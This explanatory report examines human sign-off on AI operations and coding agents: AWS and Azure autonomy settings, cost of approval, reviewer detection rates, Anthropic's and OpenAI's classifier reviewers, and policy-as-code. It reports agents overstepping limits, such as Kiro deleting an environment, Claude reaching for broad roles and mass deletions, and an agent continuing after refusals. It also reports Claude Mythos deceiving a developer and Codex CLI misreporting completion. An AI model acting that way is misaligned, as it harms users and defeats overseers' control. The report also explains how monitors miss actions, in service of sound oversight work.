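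In *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*, Takayama (2026) tested the new feature three days after its release. Turning it on required giving the agent a role with permission to make changes and then enabling those changes in the settings. AWS supplies a standard set of permissions for the role, which *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (AWS, 2026) describes as covering "operator-approved mutations". Takayama found these permissions rather broad because they allow almost everything except managing accounts and identities.

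In practice the agent can do much less. When an operator approves an action, AWS issues temporary credentials that cover only that operation and the resources it affects. The agent can perform only the operations on a list that AWS keeps. The agent will not delete resources, even if an operator approves. It also will not launch a server with its own role, because the server could then do things that the agent may not.

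Takayama tested AWS's agent by breaking a demonstration system in two ways. The first was to delete the firewall rule that let a program reach its database. The agent produced a repair plan but could not carry it out, because adding a firewall rule was not on AWS's list of permitted changes. The second fault was a missing network route. Takayama approved the repair, the agent added the route, and the program recovered. Two tests are little evidence of how reliable the agent is, but they show that it can make a change only if the change is on the list and someone approves it.

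Customers can also route repairs through the files that describe their infrastructure. In one AWS workflow, the operations agent passes its plan to Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, which edits the relevant file and submits the edit for review. Kiro can read and write files and run commands without anyone confirming each step, but a developer must accept the edit before other software deploys it.

### Azure's conflicting defaults

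In July 2025 Microsoft said that any action its agent took on a customer's behalf required approval. Microsoft's *Run Modes* now describes two modes that customers can choose between. In Review mode the agent asks for approval before changing infrastructure, and in Autonomous mode it makes the change and reports it afterwards.

A new agent starts in Review mode. But scheduled tasks start in Autonomous mode, and so do response plans, which customers write to tell the agent how to handle particular kinds of incident. The agent-wide setting applies only when a plan or task has no mode of its own. A manager who sees "Review" in the agent's settings could therefore wrongly conclude that a person approves every repair.

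The default mode for response plans also conflicts with Microsoft's advice to use Review mode for incidents in production, so customers have to change the mode of a production plan to follow that advice.

At first, permissions limit the effect of this default. A new agent can read information but cannot change anything until an administrator gives it a suitable role. According to Microsoft, even an agent in Autonomous mode has to ask a user for temporary access if it lacks the necessary permission. This protection ends when an administrator lets the agent modify a group of servers, and that administrator may not have chosen the agent's mode or know which mode it is in.

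| | AWS Ops Agent | Azure SRE Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Before the customer grants permission to make changes | Investigates and proposes | Investigates, and asks for temporary access if it needs to make a change |
| Highest grade available for infrastructure changes | Acts after approval, within AWS's list | Acts freely within its permissions, apart from blocked commands |

Azure's agent never runs commands to delete or remove resources, and it cannot use Key Vault, Microsoft's store for passwords and encryption keys. It also respects locks that administrators put on resources. But it can run commands that create role assignments, which give people or programs access to resources. AWS leaves most changes of that kind out of its agent's standard permissions. A company using Azure's agent should therefore check whether the agent has permission to grant access, particularly in Autonomous mode.

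Even in Review mode, the agent can send emails, post messages and query outside data sources without approval unless the customer adds separate controls. Microsoft stops ordinary users from using the API to create a scheduled task with more autonomy than the agent-wide setting allows, but it checks this only when they create the task. If an administrator later changes the agent-wide setting to Review, existing autonomous tasks keep running without approval.

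Microsoft suggests watching the agent's recommendations for two to four weeks and then switching to Autonomous mode for the kinds of repair that people always approve. That may be too little evidence. Suppose an alert occurs once every working day, and an engineer approves all 20 repairs over four weeks. Even if all 20 were correct, an agent that gets 14% of such repairs wrong would have about a 5% chance of getting 20 in a row right. The approvals also show only that the engineer accepted the repairs, so someone has to check separately whether they were right.

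### What vendors announced at re:Invent

*AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) describes AWS Greenlight, a service for reducing human review that AWS announced at its annual re:Invent conference on December 1, 2026. The service, available in preview, turns the limits customers set on an agent's behavior into formal rules. It then uses automated reasoning, which proves statements mathematically, to show that the agent will stay within them. AWS presents this as an alternative to testing the agent in one situation after another, which could never cover everything the agent might encounter.

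A proof can show that an agent will not break a rule, but the customer still has to choose the right rule. For example, a rule that allows the agent to restart any server would also allow it to restart every server at once.

At the same conference, the software company NeuBird introduced Incident Command, which puts an AI agent in charge of responding to an incident and brings in people when it needs their judgment. *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* (Stevens, 2026) reports an interview with NeuBird's president, Venkat Ramakrishnan. He said that installing a security patch everywhere had taken a week at one very large technology company, and that the agent could do it in "milliseconds to seconds", subject to the customer's approvals.

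A person cannot read and approve a patch in a few seconds, so a product that promises to patch that quickly must rely on approval from software or on approval a person gave before the patch existed. Customers should ask the vendor which it is, and how much slower patching would be if someone had to read each patch.

### How reliable the agents are

The published figures are mostly about diagnosis. When AWS released its agent in March 2026, it said preview customers had reported repair times up to 75% shorter and 94% accuracy in finding root causes. AWS chose which figures to publish and did not explain how customers measured accuracy. If the 94% held for a company with 200 incidents a year, the agent would misdiagnose 12 of them.

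At one of those customers, Western Governors University, the agent traced a disruption to a faulty setting, and the university resolved it in 28 minutes instead of an estimated two hours. AWS had not yet released directed actions, so the example supports using an agent to speed up diagnosis but doesn't show that an agent can safely make repairs alone.

Yang and colleagues also had their agents change existing machines. The agent that typed commands and the agent that wrote infrastructure files had never failed to create a new machine, but the first succeeded in only two thirds of these trials and the second in one third. In the switch from a standard to a spot server, three of the four kinds of agent had trouble saving a copy of the old machine before destroying it.

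Current agents would probably do better. But most repairs change something that already exists, so a company should test its agent on such changes before trusting it to make them. An agent that works well on an empty test account may not have had to preserve anything.

Microsoft also uses agents to repair its own GPU clusters. According to the description of *Supercomputers and AI Agents for Self-Remediation at Azure High Performance Computing* (2026), a QCon AI talk due in mid-December, a year ago each additional cluster needed more people to run it. Now human effort stays almost constant as the fleet grows, because central software manages capacity across data centers and AI agents handle routine failures. The agents choose from a closed set of actions, gain autonomy gradually and hand some problems to people.

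This is a better sign that agents can do routine repairs at scale than a customer testimonial would be, because Microsoft itself depends on these clusters. But the description gives no error rate and does not separate the agents' contribution from that of the new central software.

### The AWS Cost Explorer disruption

A disruption at AWS in December 2025 raised the question of what an AI agent should be able to do without a second person's approval. It affected Cost Explorer, which helps customers track their cloud spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers had let the AI agent Kiro make changes, and that it had chosen to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. The newspaper said the interruption lasted 13 hours and the engineers had not needed such approval.

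Amazon replied the next day that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and not AI. It said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. It described the interruption as brief, said no customers had asked about it, and called the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false".

Both explanations of the disruption could be partly right. A role with too many permissions explains why nothing stopped the change, but not why a person or agent chose to make it. An engineer with the same role could also have deleted the environment, but might have hesitated because customers were using it. If the Financial Times account is correct, Amazon had relied on that hesitation without making it a formal control, and lost it when it let an agent do the work.

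Amazon responded by adding safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access. This put a second person back into the process, even though Amazon denied that AI was the cause. The effect depends on what that person reviews. A colleague who approves each change could stop a deletion, but if the colleague only approves an engineer's access, one decision may cover everything the engineer and the engineer's agents do afterwards.

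In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon's online retail business had called engineers to a meeting about a series of outages, some involving AI-assisted changes. According to the newspaper, junior and mid-level engineers would now need a more senior engineer to sign off on such changes. Amazon disputed parts of the account.

### Choosing a grade

A company should choose a grade of autonomy for each kind of repair, because the same agent may be safe to leave alone with one kind but not another. The choice depends on whether people can undo a mistake, how much the mistake could affect, and how much damage occurs while the agent waits for approval.

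A rough calculation can combine these. Let *p* be the probability that a proposed repair is wrong, *c* the share of wrong repairs that a reviewer would catch, *H* the harm from a wrong repair and *W* the cost of waiting for the reviewer. Approval is worth the wait if

*p* × *c* × *H* > *W*.

*H* is higher when mistakes are hard to undo or affect many systems, and *W* is higher when time is short. A company can reduce *H* by limiting what the agent can reach. Microsoft recommends starting with permission for a single resource. It recommends permission across a whole subscription, which can hold many groups of resources, only for development and testing.

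Suppose the company with eight GPUs has a program that answers customers' questions. One night the program runs short of memory and slows down, which costs the company $50 a minute. The agent proposes restarting the program, which would take it offline for a minute. An engineer would need 20 minutes to wake up, read the proposal and approve it, so waiting for approval would cost $1,000. If restarting is the wrong repair, the company loses about $50.

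If the agent is wrong 10% of the time and the engineer would catch 80% of its mistakes, approval reduces the average loss by $4 and costs $1,000. Even if the agent were always wrong, approval would reduce the average loss by only $40. The company should put this restart on a closed list of actions the agent may do alone. It should also set a limit, such as one restart a night, after which the agent has to wake the engineer. Otherwise the agent could keep restarting a leaking program and nobody would fix the leak.

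Suppose the program has lost its connection to the customer database, and the agent proposes a new firewall rule to restore it. Waiting for approval again costs $1,000. An engineer could remove a bad rule in seconds, but if the rule opened the database to the whole internet, someone might copy the customer records first, and the company could not undo that. Assume that such a mistake would cost $500,000, that the agent makes it 2% of the time, and that the engineer would again catch 80% of mistakes. Approval then prevents an average loss of $8,000, so it is well worth the wait, even though the agent is wrong much less often than in the first case.

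Approval would remain worthwhile unless the agent's error rate fell below 0.25%. To be reasonably confident of a rate that low, the company would need to see about 1,200 firewall repairs in a row without a mistake, which could take many years. It would be quicker to let the agent make a narrower repair, restoring the exact rule that existed the day before for this one program, after checking the change log to confirm that nobody had removed it on purpose. Any other firewall change would still need the engineer's approval.

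## Testing whether an approval step is a real review

The firewall calculation assumed that an engineer would catch 80% of an agent's mistakes. With a 2% chance of a $500,000 mistake, a wait that costs $1,000 is worthwhile only if the engineer catches more than 10% of such mistakes. In a 2026 experiment, people approving an AI agent's commands caught about 17% of the dangerous ones early in a session and about 5% after 50 prompts. At those rates, the approval step would be worth its cost at the start of a session but not after 50 prompts. A company can measure its own reviewers' catch rate by mixing bad requests in with the real ones.

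### What an approval rate leaves out

As with the manager's 400 requests, a company's logs show the rejection rate (the share of all requests that reviewers refuse) but not the detection rate (the share of bad requests that they refuse). Three teams could each handle 1,000 requests and approve 97% of them with very different results:

| | Bad requests received | Bad requests refused | Good requests refused | Detection rate |
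|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 30 | 30 | 0 | 100% |
| Team B | 200 | 30 | 0 | 15% |
| Team C | 30 | 1 | 29 | 3% |

Team A makes no mistakes, Team B lets 170 bad requests through, and Team C might as well refuse at random.

Real approval records are just as hard to interpret. The FCA, the UK's financial regulator, studied more than a million technology changes firms made in 2019. Many firms send important changes to a change advisory board, a committee that decides whether they go ahead. According to Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* (2021), these boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and the regulator suggested that the boards might work more like "flight control" than a check on quality. HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021) adds that the boards at some firms had rejected no changes.

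Of the changes, 98.4% caused no incident. Major changes were about twice as likely as standard ones to cause one, so perhaps 3% of them went wrong. A board with perfect foresight would have approved nearly all of the rest, so an approval rate above 90% could result from excellent review or from no review at all. The boards that never refused anything are more suspect because they stopped no bad changes at the vote, although their questions may have led engineers to fix or withdraw some beforehand.

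### How to plant a request

A planted-request test measures detection directly:

1. For a few weeks, record every approval and refusal, and how long each took, without changing anything.
2. Write requests that are clearly wrong. Two engineers who are not taking the test should judge each one separately, and the company should use only those that both would refuse.
3. Make sure that approving a planted request does nothing.
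4. Send the requests through the normal channel at random times, and rarely enough that reviewers don't start looking for them. Include some unusual but legitimate requests, to see how often reviewers refuse good ones.
5. Compare the share caught at different hours, and by how many requests the reviewer had already handled in that session.

For the company with eight GPUs, a planted request might be a scaling rule with a maximum of 2,000 servers instead of 20. Past incidents are also a good source of planted requests. Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, describes several of its own in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In one, Claude was setting up read-only access to billing and tried to use a role with full control of the cloud account. In another, it tried to stop processes across about two thousand groups of programs and queued deletions that would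 have shut down training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs. An automatic check stopped both, but planting a similar request would show whether a human reviewer reads what a request will do.

The company should tell reviewers that it runs such tests, though not when. It should also avoid punishing individuals for a miss, because a reviewer who fears the test can pass it by refusing everything unusual. That raises the detection rate but makes the review worse, and the legitimate requests in step 4 would expose it.

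Small tests give only rough estimates. If a company plants 20 requests and the reviewers catch three, the true detection rate probably lies between 3% and 38%. That range rules out the 80% in the firewall example but is too wide to show how bad the problem is. To have a good chance of detecting a fall from 17% to 5% over a session, the company would need to plant about 105 requests early in sessions and another 105 late. One manager who handles 400 requests a year could never supply that many, so a small company has to measure only the overall rate or pool its results with other companies.

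### Anthropic's test of 1,053 people

Anthropic ran a test of this kind on Claude Code, its AI coding agent, which can ask the user for permission before it runs a command. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behavior the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, which did not run even if the tester approved it.

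The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic tested its auto mode on the same commands. In this mode, a classifier (an AI model that sorts actions into safe and dangerous) replaces the human approver. The classifier blocked 937, or 89%.

The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that it missed, or about 5%. Adding their review to the classifier's would have raised the number caught only from 937 to 943. The combination would be stronger if people and software tended to miss different things, but here the classifier also blocked nearly everything that the testers caught.

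Human testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue or habit is the most obvious explanation, but the fall could also partly reflect which testers got that far. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when to show each dangerous command, and the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

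In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. Most of these commands are probably safe, so neither figure shows on its own that users have stopped reading. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for a whole piece of work. They may reject a safe plan because they prefer a different design, but the rate still suggests that people read plans and feel free to refuse them.

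The experiment has serious limits. The testers were not working on their own systems and had nothing to lose if a command deleted somebody's data. An engineer who might have to restore the database would probably read more carefully. Anthropic sells the product that did better, and it published the results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. It does not report how often the testers or the classifier refused harmless commands in the experiment, so the 89% detection rate cannot be compared with a false-alarm rate.

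The earlier post gives some of the missing figures. On 10,000 real commands from Anthropic's employees, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. On 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, it missed 17%. Some of those cases were collected because an employee had refused the action, so people working on their own systems do catch some mistakes. Anthropic wrote then that auto mode was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and in August it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

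Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This supports the experiment's result, but users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

People did much better in a study with fewer and clearer requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without a software background supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day. In one version, 34 participants approved or refused each of 18 actions, which the interface described in plain language. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants blocked about 60% of those and allowed 94% of the actions the task required, so they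 were telling the two apart rather than just refusing often.

The results varied widely by action. Participants stopped 79% of attempts to announce publicly that the user was traveling, but only 12% of unrequested calls to the airport to confirm a flight. They may have thought the call was helpful, and an agent's mistakes in operations can look helpful too. The conditions were also unusually favorable because more than a third of the actions were out of bounds, which gave participants good reason to stay alert. A real reviewer may see hundreds of sound requests between bad ones.

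### Habit, confidence and trust in the machine

People pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it, which psychologists call habituation. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they answer AI agents' permission requests. About 48% said they read the requests carefully, 34% that they skim them, and 21% that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that the agent "defeats the point of being faster" if it needs a click every ten seconds.

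These figures probably make reviewers look more careful than they are, because people tend to overstate their own care. People who review code carefully also don't always review an agent's actions carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action, such as running a destructive command, without looking closely. The figure for the other developers was 67%, but the study is too small to show whether the two groups really differ.

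Knowing about the risks does not seem to help either. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear more stories and approve more requests. A company that responds to poor review with a training course on AI incidents should therefore plant requests before and after the course to see whether review has changed.

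Reviewers are also poor judges of their own performance. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes produced code with a hidden defect. The code passed the checks participants could run, which they knew covered only the basics. Participants caught 28 of 71 hidden defects. In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

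Time spent on the task was a better guide. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time may have come from the work that finding a defect creates. A company can still learn from approval times, because a reviewer who accepts a long infrastructure plan in four seconds has not read it.

Participants seemed more alert after a visible failure, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a task in which the checks had failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Based on these small numbers, a company running a planted-request test should hold back the results until the round is over. If it tells reviewers about a miss at once and then plants another request, it may measure them at their most alert.

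Feedback may have a more lasting benefit. After the first three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their code had done, and the share of hidden defects they caught rose from 28% to 51% in the second round. Practice could explain some of the rise. Skill also mattered. Beginners caught 17% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only a few people in each group. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

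A second problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. It can affect even a reviewer's first request of the day. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

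The effect is sometimes smaller. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, a radiography study, found that wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 among students, while correct feedback raised overall accuracy by 13.4 points. Advice from a system that is usually right can improve decisions on average and still make people worse at catching its errors. An engineer who approves an operations agent's repairs is in a similar position, because the agent's diagnosis arrives with the request. For the riskiest repairs, the company could ask the engineer to examine the evidence and write down a likely cause before seeing the agent's diagnosis.

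### What approval boards achieve

Companies relied on formal approval long before they had AI agents, and the evidence for it was already weak. DORA, a research program at Google Cloud, surveyed technology workers for its *State of DevOps 2019*. Respondents were 2.6 times more likely to belong to the lowest-performing group if significant changes needed approval from a board or a senior manager outside the team. DORA found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes. Forrester's *The New Change Management* likewise reports that sending every change to a board did not correlate with better availability or a lower failure rate.

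These are correlations from surveys. DORA's measure of performance includes speed, so any step that makes engineers wait tends to lower the score. Companies also often add approvals after failures, so failures may lead to boards as well as the reverse. It is harder to explain why the surveys found no link between boards and fewer failures, though boards could still be preventing failures at companies that make riskier changes.

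DORA's current guidance, *Streamlining change approval*, gives reasons a board might not help. Its members may be too far from the work to understand what a change will do, and if every change goes through the same process, they have no time for the dangerous ones. Waiting for approval also encourages engineers to bundle changes into bigger releases, which do more damage when they fail. DORA recommends review by a colleague on the same team, supported by automatic tests, and would keep boards for coordination and major business decisions.

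The FCA's findings are more favorable to oversight in general. At firms whose governance arrangements had been in place for more than a year, a smaller share of changes caused incidents. But the regulator also listed heavy reliance on manual review among the practices that contributed to failed changes, so good governance evidently doesn't require a person to read every change.

AI has since made the problem harder for colleagues as well as boards. Newer research by the same program, summarized in *DORA 2025* (Harvey, 2025), found that AI lets teams deliver more but often makes their systems less stable. Reviewers then have more changes to read and more reason to read them carefully. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review cannot keep up with the code that agents write.

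### How many reviewers it would take

If a company makes 10,000 changes a day and a person spends two minutes reviewing each, the reviews take 20,000 minutes, or about 333 hours. That requires 42 reviewers working eight hours a day without breaks. If the changes continue through the weekend and reviewers work five days a week, the company needs about 58.

Some companies already exceed this volume. Meta's 100,000 releases a week, for example, come to about 14,000 a day. Others are far below it. King reports in *Major tech changes more likely to cause incidents* that the financial firms in the FCA's study averaged 35,000 changes each in 2019, or about 140 per working day. One person could spend two minutes on each of those changes in under five hours.

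The answer depends mostly on how long a review takes:

| Time per change | Where the time comes from | Reviewers needed for 10,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds | Yan's participants, approving simple everyday actions | 3 |
| 2 minutes | Assumption above | 42 |
| 10.8 minutes | Tasks in which Dissanayake and colleagues' participants caught a hidden defect | 225 |

The last row includes time spent working with the agent and fixing the code, so it overstates how long review alone takes. But if three people have to approve 10,000 infrastructure changes a day between them, they have about as long for each change as Yan's participants took to decide on a $12 travel insurance policy.

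Even 42 reviewers might not be enough. Each would handle 240 changes a day, and in Anthropic's experiment detection had fallen to about 5% after 50 prompts. Limiting each reviewer to 50 changes a day would take 200 people. Attention might last longer than it did in the experiment, because two minutes of reading is more than most permission prompts get. The company would have to test that.

### When sign-off is worth keeping

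Accountability is among the good reasons to keep human approval, and a detection rate doesn't measure it. Some rules, including the security standard for payment cards, require someone other than the author to approve a change, so that no one person controls the whole process. A named approver also gives investigators someone to ask, which has some value where other records are sparse. Only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey logged or audited their agents' actions. But if the approver had only eight seconds to decide, the approval mainly establishes whom to blame.

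Approval can also deter bad requests and slow down hasty ones. Deterrence lasts only as long as people believe someone reads what they submit. A planted-request test cannot measure this effect. Delay gives colleagues time to object or notice a fault, but a timer can provide that time without a reviewer. AWS, for example, uses waiting periods between stages of a release.

The strongest reason is that people often know things the software doesn't. When Anthropic examined the dangerous actions its classifier had missed, it found that the classifier had usually recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who typed "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) had not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Asking the user is the most direct way to find out what the instruction meant.

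A person's judgment can also withstand deliberate deception. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested AI agents' hacking skills with many of their usual safeguards removed. According to Semafor's *Anthropic, OpenAI models attempt to fool humans*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos wrote malicious code and created fake accounts to urge a developer to add it to a project. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* reports that a human maintainer rejected the proposed change. This is only one case, but the maintainer was in a good position to refuse because they had a complete proposal to read and authority over the project.

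Attackers may target reviewers who are less able to catch a bad request. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers out with requests or show them harmless-looking summaries. A company that relies on approval for security should include in its tests planted requests that sound routine but would have unusual effects.

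Review works best when reviewers see few requests. According to the *Singapore Consensus*, Microsoft has argued that only uncertain or higher-impact actions should reach a person. In the studies by Anthropic and Yan, the people who did well had 18 decisions to make, and those who did worst had already made 50, but the studies differ in too many ways for a direct comparison.

Reviewers also need to see the whole plan and what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information, often because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. A short command can run a script containing almost anything. More text does not always help, though. In *Overseeing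 Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who read a long step-by-step record of an agent's work missed small errors with large consequences. Developers in Wu and colleagues' survey who inspected the exact differences between old and new code were less likely to approve destructive commands or changes to production settings.

Reviewers need time to read and the power to refuse. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that with three hours to deliver, "I'm not going to read anything". A manager who has to answer for every late project will approve in much the same way. A refusal must also stop the action. Another developer refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and carried on with the task. The developer could not tell whether it had found an acceptable alternative or a way around the refusal. A planted-request test should therefore check, after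 some of the refusals, that the agent did not do the same thing another way.

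## Choosing between written rules and case-by-case sign-off

A company whose reviewers miss most bad requests can hand some of the work to software. The company can write its rules as programs that automatically allow or refuse requests (policy-as-code), or have an AI model judge each action. Rules give consistent answers but cover only the cases their writers anticipated. Models cope better with unfamiliar requests, but nobody can predict exactly which ones they will get wrong. Either way, people still have to decide what the software should refuse and which requests need a person's approval.

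### One rule and three requests

Suppose the company with eight GPUs has grown and wants to stop large jobs from running with nobody looking after them. It decides to refuse any request for more than 16 GPUs that lacks a named owner and an end date.

A request gives the number of GPUs, the owner and the end date in labeled fields. A program called a policy engine compares these fields with the rule and returns a decision. The control plane then starts the servers, refuses the request or holds it until a person answers.

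Open Policy Agent (OPA) is an open-source policy engine with its own language, Rego. In Rego, the rule could look like this:

```
default decision := "refuse"

decision := "allow" if input.gpus <= 16

decision := "allow" if {
    input.gpus > 16
    input.owner != ""
    input.end_date != ""
}
```

The engine allows small orders, and it allows large ones if the owner and end date are filled in. It refuses everything else. OPA can return any answer the author defines, so the company could send large orders to a manager by changing the second "allow" to "ask a person".

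| Request | GPUs | Owner | End date | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapt a model to the company's documents | 8 | Blank | Blank | Allow |
| Run a larger training job | 32 | Named | Blank | Refuse |
| Run the larger job as four separate orders | 8 in each | Blank | Blank | Allow all four |

The employee who splits the order obeys the rule and gets 32 GPUs with no owner and no end date. At the summer 2026 price, they cost about $4,000 a day, or $120,000 if nobody notices for a month. The employee may not mean to cheat, and an AI agent might try smaller orders only because the large one failed.

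To close this gap, the company has to count the GPUs already running. OPA can combine a request with other data, so the rule could apply the limit of 16 to the employee's total after the order. Two orders of eight would pass and the other two would fail. The employee could still order through a colleague's account, and orders that arrive together might all pass before the count changes.

The owner field is also easy to satisfy, because the rule accepts any text, including "test". A better rule would check the name against the staff directory and limit how far off the end date can be. One of Kubernetes' optional checks has a similar weakness. Users can attach a ticket number to request an emergency exception, but Kubernetes does not verify the number.

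Small differences in a rule's wording can also change what it allows. OPA treats a missing field as undefined, which is not the same as blank. If the rule had allowed everything by default and refused only large orders with a blank owner, a large order with no owner field would have passed, a mistake that refusing by default avoids.

### Where companies apply rules

Cloud providers let customers set permission limits for a whole organization. AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)* explains that such a policy grants no permissions by itself. An action goes ahead only if the policy and the user's permissions both allow it. If a company bars GPU servers from its test accounts, even an administrator with full permissions in those accounts cannot start one. The limits do not apply to the management account that controls the organization, so a person or agent with access to that account can get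 around them. A careless limit can also lock employees out of services they need, so AWS strongly recommends testing new limits on a few accounts first.

These limits suit simple prohibitions. A company can check the details of a change after Terraform produces its plan and before Terraform applies it. HashiCorp's *Manage policies and policy sets in Terraform Enterprise* describes checks written for OPA or Sentinel, HashiCorp's own policy framework. Some Sentinel checks can also use the plan's estimated cost, so a rule could block a plan above a set price. But an engineer who starts a server through the provider's website bypasses these checks.

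A failed check doesn't always stop a change. In HashiCorp's *Enforcement Levels*, an "advisory" rule, Sentinel's default, only produces a warning. Authorized users can override a "soft mandatory" rule, but a "hard mandatory" rule blocks the change unless someone removes the rule. Terraform Enterprise adds a setting that lets authorized users override even hard mandatory rules. They can also override "mandatory" OPA rules. An auditor who sees the word "mandatory" should therefore ask who can override the rule and how often they do, because a rule that people override almost every time is as nominal as sign-off from a manager who approves everything.

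When a request reaches the cluster, Kubernetes confirms who sent it and that the sender has permission, then applies further checks called admission control. Some of these checks can modify the request, for example by filling in a missing setting, and others can only accept or reject it. A single rejection ends the request. The checks apply whichever tool sent the request, but not to requests that only read information.

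Companies also have to decide what happens if the checking software fails. A sample configuration in the Kubernetes documentation uses an outside service to check requests and allows them when that service is unavailable. This keeps programs running during an outage, but it also lets anyone who can disable the service disable the rule.

Microsoft's *Platform Engineering for the Agentic AI era* (2026) recommends checking AI-written infrastructure code at several points. The agent follows the company's patterns as it writes, tools such as OPA and Sentinel check the plan, and Azure can block the deployment. The post also predicts that more rules will move into the agent's instructions. Instructions help the agent avoid mistakes, but they are a poor replacement for the other checks because the agent that might break a rule is also the one applying it.

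An agent's own report is weak evidence that it followed its rules. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested coding agents whose rules were written in a file. In 11 of 36 steps, OpenAI's Codex CLI reported that it had completed the task even though its code passed fewer than half of the hidden tests. The code had passed the agent's own tests every time.

### A model as the reviewer

Some decisions are hard to write as rules. An instruction to "clean up the old test files" might justify deleting one folder but not another, depending on what the user meant and who else needs the files. Anthropic and OpenAI both use AI models to make such decisions for their coding agents.

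In Anthropic's auto mode, fixed rules decide the simplest cases. Claude can read files and edit those in its own project without a classifier check. The classifier checks most other actions, including shell commands and web requests. More than twenty default rules define what it should block, such as irreversible deletions, sending data to untrusted places, weakening security and interfering with jobs Claude did not create.

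The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's exact commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they cannot lead the classifier to a bad decision. It also removes the results of earlier commands, because an attacker could have planted instructions in them. The classifier therefore lacks some useful context. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel a job by its number, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked the number up or invented it.

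A quick first check errs on the side of blocking, and a slower second check re-examines whatever the first one flags. In Anthropic's tests, the second check cut false alarms from 8.5% of harmless actions to 0.4%, but raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on real cases where Claude had gone too far.

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude gets the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, control returns to the user, or Claude stops if it is running in the background with no way to ask anyone. According to the unofficial *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), scheduled jobs also wait for a person when an action matches a rule marked "ask". A company can use such a rule to leave the decision on certain actions to people, whatever the classifier would have decided.

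OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a similar reviewer for Codex, the company's coding agent. Codex works inside a sandbox that restricts which files and networks it can reach, and the reviewer considers only requests to go beyond those limits. OpenAI gives its reviewer more context than Anthropic does, including the results of commands and the agent's visible messages, and lets it look up missing facts. After a refusal, the user can approve one retry of exactly that action, but the reviewer may refuse again if the policy does not let users override that kind of refusal.

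*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how rarely this system needs a person. Of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The automated reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of those seven cases and stopped to ask the user in three. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times. The sandbox provides most of the reduction in risk, and it requires no judgment about individual actions.

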